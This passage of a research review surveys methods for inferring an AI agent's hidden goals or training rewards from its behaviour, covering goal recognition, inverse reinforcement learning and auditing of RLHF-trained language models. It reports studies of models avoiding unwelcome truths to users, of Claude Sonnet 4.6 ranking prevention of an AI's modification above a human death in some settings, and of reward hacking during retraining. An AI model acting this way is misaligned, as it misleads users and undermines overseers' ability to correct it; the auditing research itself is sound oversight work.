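Suppose some agents have a position bias and open the first folder in the list, here "AI policy", 60% of the time. Agents with the replacement goal also open it 60% of the time, so seeing an agent open "AI policy" doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

If the company gives this habit a prior of 5%, taken from the prior for doing the task, three openings make the habit 75% likely and leave the replacement goal at 15%. The habit starts out five times as probable as the goal and remains so however often the agent opens the folder, so the goal's probability can never rise above one in six. The company could tell the habit and the goal apart by changing the order of the list.

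A company that hadn't thought of the habit would have reported 59% with no sign that an explanation was missing, because Bayes' rule always makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 100%. A partial check is to calculate how well the whole list predicted the data, and a poor prediction is a reason to look for a missing explanation. The original three goals together gave three openings of "AI policy" a probability of only 0.4%, compared with 46% for three openings of "sales".

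Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested what goal-recognition methods do when the right answer is missing. Their own method, WoRD, learns from recorded paths how agents move towards a destination. It then generates plausible paths to each candidate and compares them with the path so far. In 200 simulated trips, the researchers removed the true destination from the list and left three wrong ones:

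| Method | Average probability of its top choice | Trips where this was at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 80% | 3% |
| Particle filter | 82% | 38% |
| Simple rule using distance and heading | 98% | 95% |
| OWR, an earlier method | 100% | 100% |

OWR compares the agent's movement with one reference path per destination. When none of the paths fitted, it gave all the probability to the destination whose path came closest. WoRD did better, but it still put an average of 80% on a destination the agent was not heading for.

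Adding wrong destinations did less harm. WoRD was right 93% of the time with two candidates and 75% of the time with six decoys added. The average probability of its top choice fell from 91% to 60%, so its lower confidence was some warning of the errors. For an observer of the folder agent, this favours listing too many candidates over too few.

### Accuracy after seeing part of a plan

Goal-recognition researchers usually measure how accuracy changes with the share of a plan that the observer sees. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* compares language models with a landmark method, which counts how many of the necessary steps towards each goal the agent has taken. The problems came from four standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages, and had an average of about 14 candidate goals.

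Observers could name several goals as tied, and their answer counts as correct in the paper if it includes the true goal. The figures in brackets give only partial credit for ties, so an answer that names four goals, including the true one, earns a quarter of a point.

| Share of actions seen | Average number seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 45% (39%) | 67% (28%) | 47% (15%) | 44% (16%) |
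| 50% | 11.8 | 69% (64%) | 77% (54%) | 45% (32%) | 36% (23%) |
| 100% | 21.3 | 99% (89%) | 97% (94%) | 79% (66%) | 45% (32%) |

With a tenth of the actions visible, the landmark method beats GPT-OSS when ties get partial credit. GPT-OSS scores much higher without partial credit, but it named an average of 4.9 goals, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from seeing more actions, and the paper concludes that the model relied on prior knowledge of such problems.

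GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The paper attributes this to how well each model combines evidence. Another possible reason is that GPT-OSS did more reasoning, since it wrote about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200.

The models' explanations show some ways an observer can misuse a few observations. In one problem, GPT-5.4 narrowed the list to four goals that included the right one, then chose a wrong one. GPT-OSS sometimes noticed that the visible actions couldn't have directly followed one another. In one such case it gave every goal the same score, although the only problem was that the record left out some actions. GPT-4o tended to favour whichever goal came first, so an observer, like an agent, can have a position bias.

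A strict planning method can make a similar mistake when an action doesn't fit its model of a goal. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe a cook who picks up and chops an onion, picks up a plate, and goes back to cooking. If the observer's model of making soup doesn't include a plate, a strict method rules out soup as the goal. Their method still gives soup some probability, so the rest of the cook's behaviour still counts as evidence.

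Older results show a similar rise in accuracy as more of the plan becomes visible. In *The More the Merrier?!* (2020), which includes wrong observations as well as missing ones, one landmark-based method was right 51% of the time with a quarter of the plan visible, 74% with half and 97% with all of it. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) reports that the main limitation of its approach is handling plans that are at most 30% visible.

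Abdelwahed and colleagues report 85% accuracy for a landmark method that sees a tenth of a plan. This can be reconciled with the figures above because they define accuracy as the share of candidate goals that the method correctly accepts or rejects. With 20 candidates, a method that picks one wrong goal still correctly rejects 18 others, so it scores 90%.

The visible share of a plan is also a poor measure of evidence. In a simple domain with two candidate goals, the landmark method was right 87% of the time after one action. In a domain about robots moving containers at a dock, with about seven candidates, it was right only 38% of the time, after nearly six actions on average. The number of candidates explains part of the difference. The rest probably depends on how differently an agent would act under each goal, as with the folders.

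These tests also select the visible actions at random from the whole plan, so even a small sample can include a revealing step near the end. Someone watching an agent from the start has a harder task. Anschel and Keren tested this harder case on real cars at roundabouts, where drivers follow much the same curve until they turn off. Averaged over the whole trip, WoRD's top choice was the right exit 71% of the time. For pedestrians at intersections, it was right 66% of the time.

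(The paper also reports how often each method was confident and wrong, but these figures look unreliable. For one method at the roundabouts, the rate is 48%, although its top choice was wrong only 37% of the time.)

### Recovering a whole reward function

All these observers had a list of goals to choose from. Recovering a reward function with no list takes far more data. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an observer needs to estimate the set of all rewards that would make an agent's behaviour optimal. (The answer is a set because some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.) In the hardest problems, the number of samples is at least of this order:

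(H³SA / ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S)

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The observer wants an error of at most ε and accepts a probability δ of missing that target. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many.

This bound assumes that the observer already knows the agent's policy. The samples are tests of where actions lead, so a company that built the agent's environment might not need them. Metelli and colleagues give a separate bound for an observer who knows the environment but has to learn the policy from the agent's choices. In the hardest problems, the observer must see at least this many:

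S × H × ln(1/δ) / (8 × ln(1/(1 − π)))

The new symbol, π, is the lowest nonzero probability with which the agent takes any action. With ten states, ten steps, a 5% chance of failure and π = 10%, the observer needs at least 355 choices. With π = 1%, it needs about 3,700, and the number grows without limit as π approaches zero. Rare choices matter because Metelli and colleagues assume a perfect agent, which takes an action only if nothing else is better. Seeing such an agent open "personnel" once would show that it values doing so as much as its usual choice.

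They also let the observer ask what the agent would do in any state. Someone who has only a log must wait for each state to come up. According to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the chance that N independent episodes miss at least one of the states the agent visits is at most S(1 − p)^N, where S is the number of those states and p is the chance that an episode includes the rarest of them. If an agent reaches some state in 5% of sessions, there is a 36% chance that 20 sessions will all miss it, and it takes 59 sessions to bring that chance below 5%.

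*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) cites a result that on the order of H⁴S²C/ε² samples are enough for an observer with a fixed set of records, ignoring logarithmic factors. C is larger when the records cover the relevant situations poorly.

The observer needs much less data if it can assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, as in the taxi study. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for an agent that chooses by softmax, the squared error in the weights falls roughly in proportion to *d/n*, a ratio that doesn't include the number of states. Here *n* is the number of independent episodes. When actions have predictable results and the model of the agent is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With 22 features, *d/n* is 1.1 after 20 episodes and 0.002 after 9,000. Villin, Freihaut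 and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the observer may need fewer episodes if it can choose the environments.

Even so, cutting the error in the weights to a tenth of its size takes about 100 times as many episodes. With the list of three goals, about eight more picks, on average, raise the odds of the replacement goal over browsing tenfold. But those odds compare only the goals on the list, and they would rise just as fast if the agent were opening the first folder out of habit.

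## Can a language model's training objective be recovered from its outputs?

A shortage of data is less of a problem when the agent is a language model, because an observer can request as many replies as they can pay for. Researchers can also choose the true objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common late stage of training, a program called a reward model scores a language model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers can train a model on a reward they know, and then try to recover that reward from the replies alone. (The model may end up with a goal that differs from its reward, so this tests whether an observer can find what the training rewarded.)

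### A whole reply as one action

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. The observer therefore knows exactly what state each action produces, which is rare in inverse reinforcement learning.

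Most attempts to recover a reward use a simpler version, in which the prompt is the state and the whole reply is a single action. The reward is often a weighted sum:

R(reply) = θ·φ(reply)

The taxi model had the same form, but here φ is a list of numbers that describe the text. These numbers usually come from inside a language model, so a single weight in θ has no obvious meaning.

Treating a reply as one step suits ordinary RLHF because the reward model scores the entire response, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. But the observer then can't tell which words contributed to the reward. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where a database query with one wrong column gets a single score that applies equally to its correct parts. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers a separate reward for each token directly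 from a model trained on example texts.

The one-step version also leaves out anything an agent does to prepare for a later action. The folder agent opens "AI policy" to get information it will use afterwards, and a method that scores each reply in isolation can't represent the value of that information.

### Why the observer needs a baseline

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from what such training would produce if it worked perfectly:

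P(reply | trained model) ∝ P(reply | baseline model) × exp(R(reply)/β)

The baseline is the model before RLHF, and β is the strength of the penalty. This is softmax choice with temperature β, except that the starting probabilities come from the baseline.

Suppose the baseline gives a friendly reply to a question 10% of the time and a curt one 20% of the time, while the trained model gives them 40% and 10% of the time. Training has made the friendly reply four times as likely and the curt one half as likely, so the friendly reply's reward is higher by β ln 8, or about 2.1β. Someone who saw only the trained model would see a four-to-one preference for the friendly reply and underestimate how strongly the training favoured it.

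An outsider may be able to collect replies but not see their probabilities. Suppose one model wrote the friendly reply and the other wrote the curt one. The odds that the trained model wrote the friendly one are (0.4 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.1), or 8 to 1, which again equals exp(difference in reward / β). A program that learns to guess which model wrote which reply therefore learns the reward, up to an unknown constant for each prompt.

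### Models trained to be less toxic

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reward of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The true reward came from a classifier that scores how toxic a text is. Their method searches for a reward that scores non-toxic text above toxic text, and it penalises wrong rankings more heavily than it rewards correct ones.

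According to the main text, the recovered rewards matched people's labels on 84% of comments for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, but error rates in an appendix imply about 75% and 85%. These results seem to come from an idealised case, in which comments that people had labelled non-toxic stood in for the outputs of a perfectly trained model. If so, the method was mostly learning people's labels, and the hidden reward had little influence on the results.

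The recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the true classifier did. For an auditor this is a fault, because an exact copy of the objective would reproduce its mistakes. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the classifier on whether a comment was toxic for only 72% of test comments. A failed reward that classified every comment as non-toxic agreed with the classifier on 64%.

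That failed reward came from a 70-million-parameter model whose toxicity had barely changed during training. If the trained model and the baseline write the same way, an observer has no difference from which to infer the reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the smaller model's recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards had an F1 above 0.80, but some gave high scores to non-toxic comments while others gave very low scores to toxic ones. They call this variety a strength because each reward might reflect a different human preference. But all eight came from the same data, so the variety is better evidence of ambiguity than of different preferences.

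Recovered rewards can also respond differently to the same change in a text. When the researchers removed an insult from one comment, the true reward rose from 1.3 to 4.1. The larger model's recovered reward rose from −8.7 to −2.3, while the smaller model's barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.39.

As a further test, Joselowitz and colleagues trained new models on the recovered rewards. With the smaller model, this cut the measured probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, about as much as training on the true reward did (6.7%). With the larger model, even the true reward lowered it only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the similar result for the recovered reward (22.3%) is little evidence of how well the recovery worked.

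### The Alignment Auditor

A reward that fits well may be one of many, so Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a posterior over the weights. They tested models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. Their method has six steps:

1. For each prompt, collect one continuation from the trained model and one from the baseline. In the toxicity tests, these were about 20 tokens long.
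2. Convert both continuations into features by averaging the language model's internal states, and subtract the baseline's features from the trained model's. Call the result Δφ.
3. Treat the trained model's continuation as the preferred one. The Bradley–Terry model, which is softmax choice between two options, gives this preference a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−α θ·Δφ)), where α is one divided by the temperature.
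4. Start with a prior that centres every weight on zero, and multiply it by the probabilities of all the pairs. Approximate the resulting posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight.
5. Do this in five rounds, each with a fifth of the pairs, using the posterior from one round as the prior for the next.
6. Train the baseline model on the average reward under the posterior, and compare the result with a model trained on the true reward.

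Pairwise accuracy is how often the recovered reward gives the trained model's continuation the higher score, so random guessing would get 0.5. The log-determinant measures the spread of the posterior, so a lower value means a narrower posterior.

| Objective and model | Rounds | Pairwise accuracy | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity, Llama 1B | 1 | 0.760 | −196 |
| Low toxicity, Llama 1B | 5 | 0.752 | −897 |
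| Low toxicity, Llama 8B | 5 | 0.773 | −1,285 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 1B | 5 | 0.725 | −778 |
| Helpfulness, Llama 8B | 5 | 0.729 | −1,184 |

Even the true reward would not score 1 on this test, because the baseline sometimes writes the better continuation. An accuracy of 0.73 could therefore be close to the best possible or well short of it, depending on how much the two models' outputs overlap. Helpfulness may also be harder to recover because this reward depends only on the reply, but a reply's helpfulness depends on the question.

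The paper also describes the probabilities as well calibrated, but the evidence for this is hard to interpret. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, is 0.053 for the 1B toxicity model after five rounds. A prediction on the wrong side of 50% has a squared error of at least 0.25, so being wrong on 24.8% of pairs would give a Brier score of at least 0.062, and the two figures can't describe the same predictions.

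### A narrow posterior can be wrong

Bou and colleagues interpret the log-determinant's fall from −196 to −897 as a dramatic reduction in ambiguity. Because their approximation treats the weights as independent, the log-determinant is the sum of the weights' log variances, so a small drop in each variance can add up to a large total. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers this Llama model uses to represent a token, the typical standard deviation fell by only about 16%. The 8B model uses twice as many numbers, so its lower log-determinant doesn't mean that the auditor knows each weight more precisely.

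Splitting the data into rounds shouldn't narrow an exact posterior, since Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive together or in five batches. If the single-round estimate used all the pairs, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation. If it used only a fifth of them, the narrowing may reflect more data. Pairwise accuracy fell slightly, although the recovered reward got better at scoring single texts as toxic or not.

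A posterior can also become narrow around the wrong answer. Suppose that training rewarded low toxicity, that less toxic replies tend to be shorter, and that an auditor's only feature is which reply is shorter. If the trained model wrote the shorter reply in 70% of pairs, the estimated weight on shortness would settle at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Its standard error would be about 0.22 after 100 pairs and 0.02 after 10,000. The auditor would be almost certain that training had rewarded short replies, and more pairs would increase that certainty.

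The same thing can happen if the likelihood is wrong. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from an idealised account of RLHF, but real training may stop early or change the model's style in ways that earned no reward. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features is too simple for complex behaviour and that poor features can hide what matters.

One test of the posterior's uncertainty added irrelevant keywords to some texts. The variance of the recovered reward separated these texts from clean ones much better than the toxicity classifier's score did. The variance also had a correlation of 0.99 with a text's distance from the training data. But when the reward is a weighted sum of features, texts with unusually large feature values get a high variance almost automatically. The test is useful for spotting strange inputs, but it gives little evidence about whether the reward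 is right on ordinary ones.

Retraining is a harder test, because a model in training will find replies that score well without having the quality the score is supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the round-one estimate, it hacked the reward by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words. With the estimates from rounds two to five, the model wrote coherent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

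This is the paper's best evidence that the later estimates were useful. It doesn't show that they were the true reward, since different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The researchers could also check with a known classifier whether the retraining had worked. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would instead have to compare the retrained model with the original trained one. That comparison is possible, but it wouldn't show how the two models might differ on other prompts.

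### Predicting well with the wrong reward

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), another study from the same group, compared recovered rewards directly with the true one. Its method gives extra weight to pairs that the current estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The researchers measured how well each recovered reward classified text as toxic, and how far its scores were from the true reward's after removing differences in scale and starting point. This distance ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for opposite scores.

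| Method, on a 410-million-parameter model | F1 as a classifier | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| With extra weight on hard pairs | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| The same, using toxicity labels to find the hard cases | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The best classifier was farther from the true reward than the ordinary method was, although the paper's text says the opposite. The closest match required labels showing which texts were toxic, and an observer who doesn't know the objective wouldn't know which labels to collect.

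### Objectives not known in advance

Beigi and colleagues tested a wider range of objectives using five existing reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that had to pick out the trained model's reply from four baseline replies. The recovered rewards ranked replies much as the true ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. GPT-4 preferred models trained on the recovered rewards to the original trained models 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This comparison would also work for a hidden objective.

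Beigi and colleagues then split each recovered reward into features that a person could interpret. In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the suspicious features included repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The method needed roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour to identify which features were suspicious. They acknowledge that this limits its use against behaviour nobody has anticipated.

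*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for unexpected objectives in the training data instead. It searches for concepts that separate replies people preferred from those they rejected, so that developers can find unwanted lessons before a model learns them. The method requires access to that data, so an outsider who has only the model's outputs can't use it.

The choice of prompts limits all these methods. Patel and colleagues note that they chose their 20,000 pairs to study toxicity, so the recovered reward may not reflect other preferences the model has learned. If training had also given the folder agent an interest in its own replacement, its replies to toxic prompts would probably show no sign of it, however many the company collected.

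## What do language models' choices of tasks and files show about their goals?

To find out what a model favours in general, an observer has to offer it many different choices. Since 2025, several groups have done this by letting models pick tasks or by logging which files they open. In most of these studies nobody knows the model's true goal, but the researchers can check whether its choices stay the same when something irrelevant changes, and whether they predict what it does elsewhere.

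### Choosing between two tasks

Wang and colleagues ran three experiments on twenty models, and each model had to do the task it picked. In one, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, drawn from 200 questions in ten categories. In the third, it chose between two office tasks, drawn from 180 tasks in nine industries.

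For the questions and the office work, the researchers fitted a score for each option, using softmax choice with an extra term for position:

odds of picking the first option = 10^((first score − second score + position bias) / 400)

This is the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The position term is large for some models. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points on the office work, so it would pick the first of two equally rated tasks 257 times as often as the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two questions by about five to one, but the first of two office tasks by about three to one. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average.

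After this correction, the top and bottom categories of question were typically more than 600 points apart, which means a model would pick the better-liked one 97% of the time. The models tended to agree on the categories, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between two models' scores. They liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products or making ethical judgments. They agreed less on industries, where the median correlation was 0.53, with professional and scientific work at the top and real estate at the bottom.

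The experiment on length compared three tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, with three creative ones, such as writing metaphors. When output lengths were matched, most models chose the shorter version of a tedious task more often than the shorter version of a creative one. The difference was larger in more capable models, so a general preference for writing less can't explain it. But the tedious tasks had answers that could be wrong, and a longer list gives more chances for a mistake. A model avoiding errors might therefore make the same choices as one avoiding tedium.

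Wang and colleagues also report that models seek "leisure". They let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent questions that would elicit similar writing. Given a choice, nearly every model preferred these questions to every category of real questions. One weakness is that the 20 leisure questions were the only ones in the set that a language model had written. A more basic problem is that leisure questions elicit the kind of text a model produces when nobody asks for anything in particular. Picking one may therefore show only that the model is likely to produce such text, which it could do without wanting leisure.

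The finding on unwelcome truths came from a larger set of 514 questions, which the models labelled on 15 features. With the other features held constant, questions scored 310 points lower when an honest answer was likely to be unwelcome to the person asking, which means odds of about six to one against a model choosing them. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. Models also favoured questions from people who sounded distressed, so they weren't simply avoiding unhappy people. But these experiments don't show whether models avoid unwelcome truths to please users, to spare them pain, or to stay away from topics that their training treated as risky.

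The labels are uncertain too. Agreement among the twenty models was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced each model's own labels with the majority's, the new scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with the old ones, and they differed most for obscene questions and unwelcome truths. Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their claim, because a model avoids the questions that it labels uncomfortable itself. The size of the effect therefore also depends on whose labels are used.

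They argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. This is plausible for the aversion to real estate, which no developer has an obvious reason to encourage. However, they couldn't test where any preference came from, because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

### Preferences with nothing at stake

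Most earlier studies asked models to choose between descriptions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. Nothing happened afterwards, so these are stated preferences. The researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with its own average μ and spread σ, which gives:

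P(x over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Here Φ turns the standardised difference into a probability. If the averages are equal, the result is 50%.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent instead of seeming to prefer one outcome. Larger models' answers fitted a single ranking better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", including some in which a model values itself above people. They also looked for these utilities inside the networks.

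A model forced to choose will give an answer even if it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in described scenarios, which the paper calls "revealed" although they had no consequences for the models. When models could decline to rank abstract values, the two correlated much more strongly. When they could also answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

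*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) most directly tests whether such a ranking works as a goal. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted rankings for seven models, which predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write a competition entry, such as an essay or a grant abstract, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the offer.

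| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often it produced the better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked highly | Outcome it ranked low | 51% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 77% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 41% |

The 51% is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, since they did when plainly instructed to, but the outcomes they had said they preferred didn't lead them to do so. Work was no better when favoured outcomes were offered than when nothing was, which counts against the objection that even the low-ranked outcomes were often good ones, such as saving the lives of people from a less favoured country. However, a model may give little weight to a promise in a prompt about an imaginary sponsor, in which case the test understates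 how much its preferences would affect its work if the stakes were real.

Preferences inferred from decisions do somewhat better. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models descriptions of patients, asked separately for a probability of disease and a decision, and inferred the weights on different errors that best explained the decisions. For example, a model that diagnoses a disease whenever it puts the probability above 20% is acting as though a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. They report that the inferred weights described the models' actions much better than the weights the models stated. The models were substantially but not perfectly consistent, and all of them had trouble describing their own weights or adopting ones that the researchers specified. The method also assumes that the stated probability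 is the model's real belief, which might not be true.

### When the setting changes

If a preference is a fixed property of a model, it should stay the same when the setting changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 1.2 million choices by five models. Each model faced the same choices both with no stated purpose and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

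Some of the choices were about countries, such as which of two has "better vibes". For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of settings, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons. To see whether any change of prompt would do this, they took one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and reworded its instructions or changed its sampling temperature. The choices differed significantly in only 10% of the comparisons for rewording and 5% for temperature.

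*Other choices* repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' study with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking was similar across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the exchange rate between two outcomes, such as money and lives, the largest of five estimates from different settings was typically 2.47 times the smallest. Because the estimates are noisy, some of that gap would appear even if the rate were the same in every setting.

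In one result relevant to the folder agent, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. A company that tested for self-preservation in only one of these settings could get very different results depending on which it chose. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's own preferences shifted or it was guessing what the user would want in a school essay.

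The same doubt applies to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), which had twelve models choose between a standard and a premium version of a product in about 140,000 trials. On average, models chose the premium version more than twice as often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested buying for practical reasons. Much of this may be good service, since a person who mentions a treat probably wants the premium version. But models also chose it 36% more often when the money came from a gift card rather than a bank account, even though the buyer could keep whatever was left in either case. Neither larger size nor written reasoning reliably reduced the effect of the cues.

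A model's preference between two options can depend on what else is on the menu. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models always preferred clear improvements and rarely chose in cycles. But adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others often changed the strength of their preference between the original two. Under softmax choice, it would stay the same, because the odds between two options depend only on their own values. An observer who used softmax choice to interpret the folder agent's clicks would assume that adding a fifth, useless folder had no effect on the odds between "sales" and "AI policy", but these results suggest that it might.

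Some of this instability could come from mistakes, not preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, therefore infer both together. Their models played games in which helping a partner or the environment could cost them money. The preferences are weights on the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The probability of an action is:

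(1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(planning ahead) + ω × P(looking one round ahead)] + ε / number of actions

Here ε is how often the model picks at random and ω is how often it considers only the current round. Each P is the softmax probability of the action under the corresponding kind of planning, adjusted for a tendency to repeat the last action. A small contribution to a shared fund can then come from selfishness or short-sightedness, and the posterior gives both explanations some probability.

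The researchers also gave the three language models 15 sets of choices outside the games, ten of them established tests and five designed for the study. In these, the models gave about as much weight to a partner's money as to their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. Their concern for the environment also shrank in the games, and it nearly disappeared in one about a shared resource. However, a model of the agent's behaviour fitted in one game predicted its choices in the others with some success. So the games measured something that persisted from one to the next, but it was different from what the separate tests measured.

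### Reading without acting

A record of the files an agent opens is evidence about its goal only if the agent reads what the goal requires, and agents often don't. The record may therefore not be better evidence than a hypothetical choice, even though it shows what the agent actually read.

Kozachek and Srivastava put ten models into folders of public-service records. In 27.3% of the models' 93,594 turns, the agent reread a file. Only the agent could change the folders, so it could rarely learn anything new by rereading. An observer who assumed that agents read what is useful to them would infer that the models had a strong and lasting interest in these files, even though the files were very dull.

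The researchers also recorded whether each run produced anything, meaning that the agent wrote a file or set itself a task.

| Instruction | Runs that read the records | Runs that produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Open, such as "Do what you want" | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing" | 90% | 19% |
| Write a short summary of the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

Agents given open instructions read most often but did the least with what they read. 80% of their runs ended at the turn or time limit without a file, so most of their reading led to no visible decision.

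One sympathetic explanation is that the agents re-read files because they were waiting for work. In 32% of open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask a user for one. But the agents could have ended their runs, and in about half the runs they wrote no file and gave no sign that anything was missing.

The models also behaved very differently from one another. Claude Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. Mistral Small repeated the same actions for 50 turns, and in one run it spent its last turn on the file it had read first. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) likewise found patterns specific to each model when agents had no task. In Wang and colleagues' free sessions, GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical pictures.

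An agent's interest in files can also depend on how its developer set it up. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) didn't explore its files unless its standing instructions encouraged this. When they did, it often got stuck rereading the same files.

In these cases the extra reading only wasted time. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) describes a game in which reading can also make a task harder. An agent can go back in time and change one event, but it can't change what a record shows once it has read that record. In one world, the task succeeds only if some scrolls are framed and a wall is booked. An agent that immediately goes back and has the scrolls framed succeeds 60% of the time, which is how often the wall is booked. An agent that first looks at the framer's photo succeeds only 30% of the time. Claude Haiku looked at the photo even after working out the 60% figure and correctly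 explaining that a bad photo would make the task impossible.

Haiku seems much more likely to have looked at the photo out of a habit of checking before acting, which is useful in ordinary work, than because it wanted to fail or wanted to see the photo for its own sake. But an observer who assumed that Haiku chose information sensibly would have to infer one of those two goals, because looking had negative value here.

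### Acting without a task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, went further and removed the goal, replacing the task description with "xxxx" in situations taken from the middle of real tasks. The agent could still see its earlier actions and the current state of the world. They instructed it to think first and allowed it to ask a question instead of acting. The three environments were a simulated household, a set of science experiments and an online shop.

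| Model | Acted anyway: household | Science | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81% | 37% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73% | 42% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 92% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 92% | 92% |

Some agents wrote that the task was missing and then carried on. They were most likely to do so when the situation suggested a next step. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time when, for example, it was holding an object next to a place to put it, and 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

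The agents may have inferred a goal from the earlier actions, much as the people watching Baker and colleagues' maze did, so this doesn't quite show that they acted without one. Those actions came from an agent that did have a goal, and a person who found themselves holding a book next to a shelf might reasonably guess what they had been doing.

A second experiment rules out this explanation for some cases. Liu and colleagues replaced the models' task with a complete new one for which the original next action was wrong, and kept everything else the same. As the models trained on examples of successful work, they became more likely to take the original action anyway. In one case, a model wrote that its task was to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Someone reading its thoughts would have identified the task correctly but mispredicted the action.

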